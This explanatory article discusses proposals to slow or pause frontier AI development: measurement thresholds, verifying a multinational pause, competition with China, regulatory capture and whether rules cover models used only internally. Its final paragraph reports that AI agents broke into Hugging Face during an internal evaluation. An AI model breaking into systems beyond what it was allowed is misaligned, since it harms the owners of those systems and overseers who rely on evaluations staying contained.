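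A model can be harmless when it suggests code to an engineer but risky when it can start training runs by itself, even though its weights haven't changed.

The available measurements all have weaknesses. Training compute is fairly easy to count, but it becomes a poorer guide to a model's capabilities each year as methods improve. The share of research that AI leads is more relevant, but Anthropic's figure came from Claude's ratings of its own work. A threshold could also use the pace of progress, and Anthropic's is set at a twofold acceleration. METR's estimates of that pace depended heavily on its assumptions, so a company near the line could argue either way in good faith. Using several rough measures would be safer than relying on one, with a review starting when any of them crosses its threshold.

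### Checking that others have stopped

In June, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way everyone could verify. In its view, a credible pause needs several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. They would have to agree beforehand on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

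Anthropic draws a comparison with the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. Inspectors could count missiles and watch soldiers destroy them. Training runs are much easier to hide, and the chips they use have many other purposes. The temptation to cheat is also large, because anyone who continues while others stop could take the lead. Even good inspection doesn't guarantee compliance. The United States accused Russia of building a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019.

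Large data centres are hard to conceal, but an inspector who finds one still has to learn whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. A waiting period is harder to check than a pause, because the company may go on doing research and the inspector must establish which model did that research. Evaluators who work inside the company could find out by reading its logs. A foreign government that suspected the company would have to trust those evaluators or send its own.

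Under SB 27, independent checks on the reports that companies must publish would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the limit on research computing takes effect. Lifland and colleagues point out that the regulator would have no power to audit in the meantime.

### Rivals who don't wait

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that a pause is "literally impossible" and that Elon Musk would never slow down, let alone China. Musk was among the executives who endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace in September, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). This is only weak evidence against Giansiracusa, because endorsing a slowdown requires no sacrifice until someone has to carry it out.

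A law would bind all American companies, but not their foreign rivals. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks US laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If a 60-day wait delayed American companies by 126 days, as Gould and Bostock estimate, it would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead. Amodei thinks the United States has time for reasonable precautions and can also slow China down, for example by tightening controls on chip exports. Lifland thinks this isn't enough, because he expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far more than any lead allows. He would pause AI research now and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

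They disagree mostly about how long safety research needs. A domestic delay makes sense if a few extra months are enough, but if the research needs a decade, the delay is useful mainly as practice for an international agreement.

### Rules written by the companies they bind

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes Amodei as asking the government to impose his proposed rules on every frontier company, and reports an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. Critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. For example, a leading company might want tests that it already passes and newcomers can't afford. Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that people had accused Anthropic of this before.

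Parts of the proposal don't fit the accusation. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so small competitors would be exempt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, explains that Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and AI companies to stay liable for harm even when they have complied with every regulation. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite on both state law and liability.

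Capture could still happen later, when officials write the details. Anthropic knows more than any agency about how to measure a model's contribution to research, and an agency with few experts will borrow its methods. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring companies to give government evaluators access, as the SAFE draft would, so that the evaluators don't depend on a company's goodwill.

### Models that nobody releases

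Medical device law focuses mostly on sale and use, because an ultrasound program can't mislead a nurse until someone uses it. But a frontier model can do a lot before release, including building its successor. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have a related weakness. The AI Act's preamble suggests that the obligations should not cover a model that a company uses only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. It is debatable whether research on the next model counts as such a process.

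If approval is needed only for release, as under the MONITOR Act, a company could train four generations of a model in private and submit only the last, without any outsider having examined the first three. Such a rule could also encourage secrecy, because a company could avoid the test by keeping a model internal. Anthropic has already paused the general release of new frontier models for safety reasons while continuing its research.

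Amodei's proposal, the SAFE draft and SB 27 would all cover internal use. They would be harder to enforce than rules that apply at release, because a release is public and an internal experiment isn't. But they would at least apply at the right time, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal evaluation.
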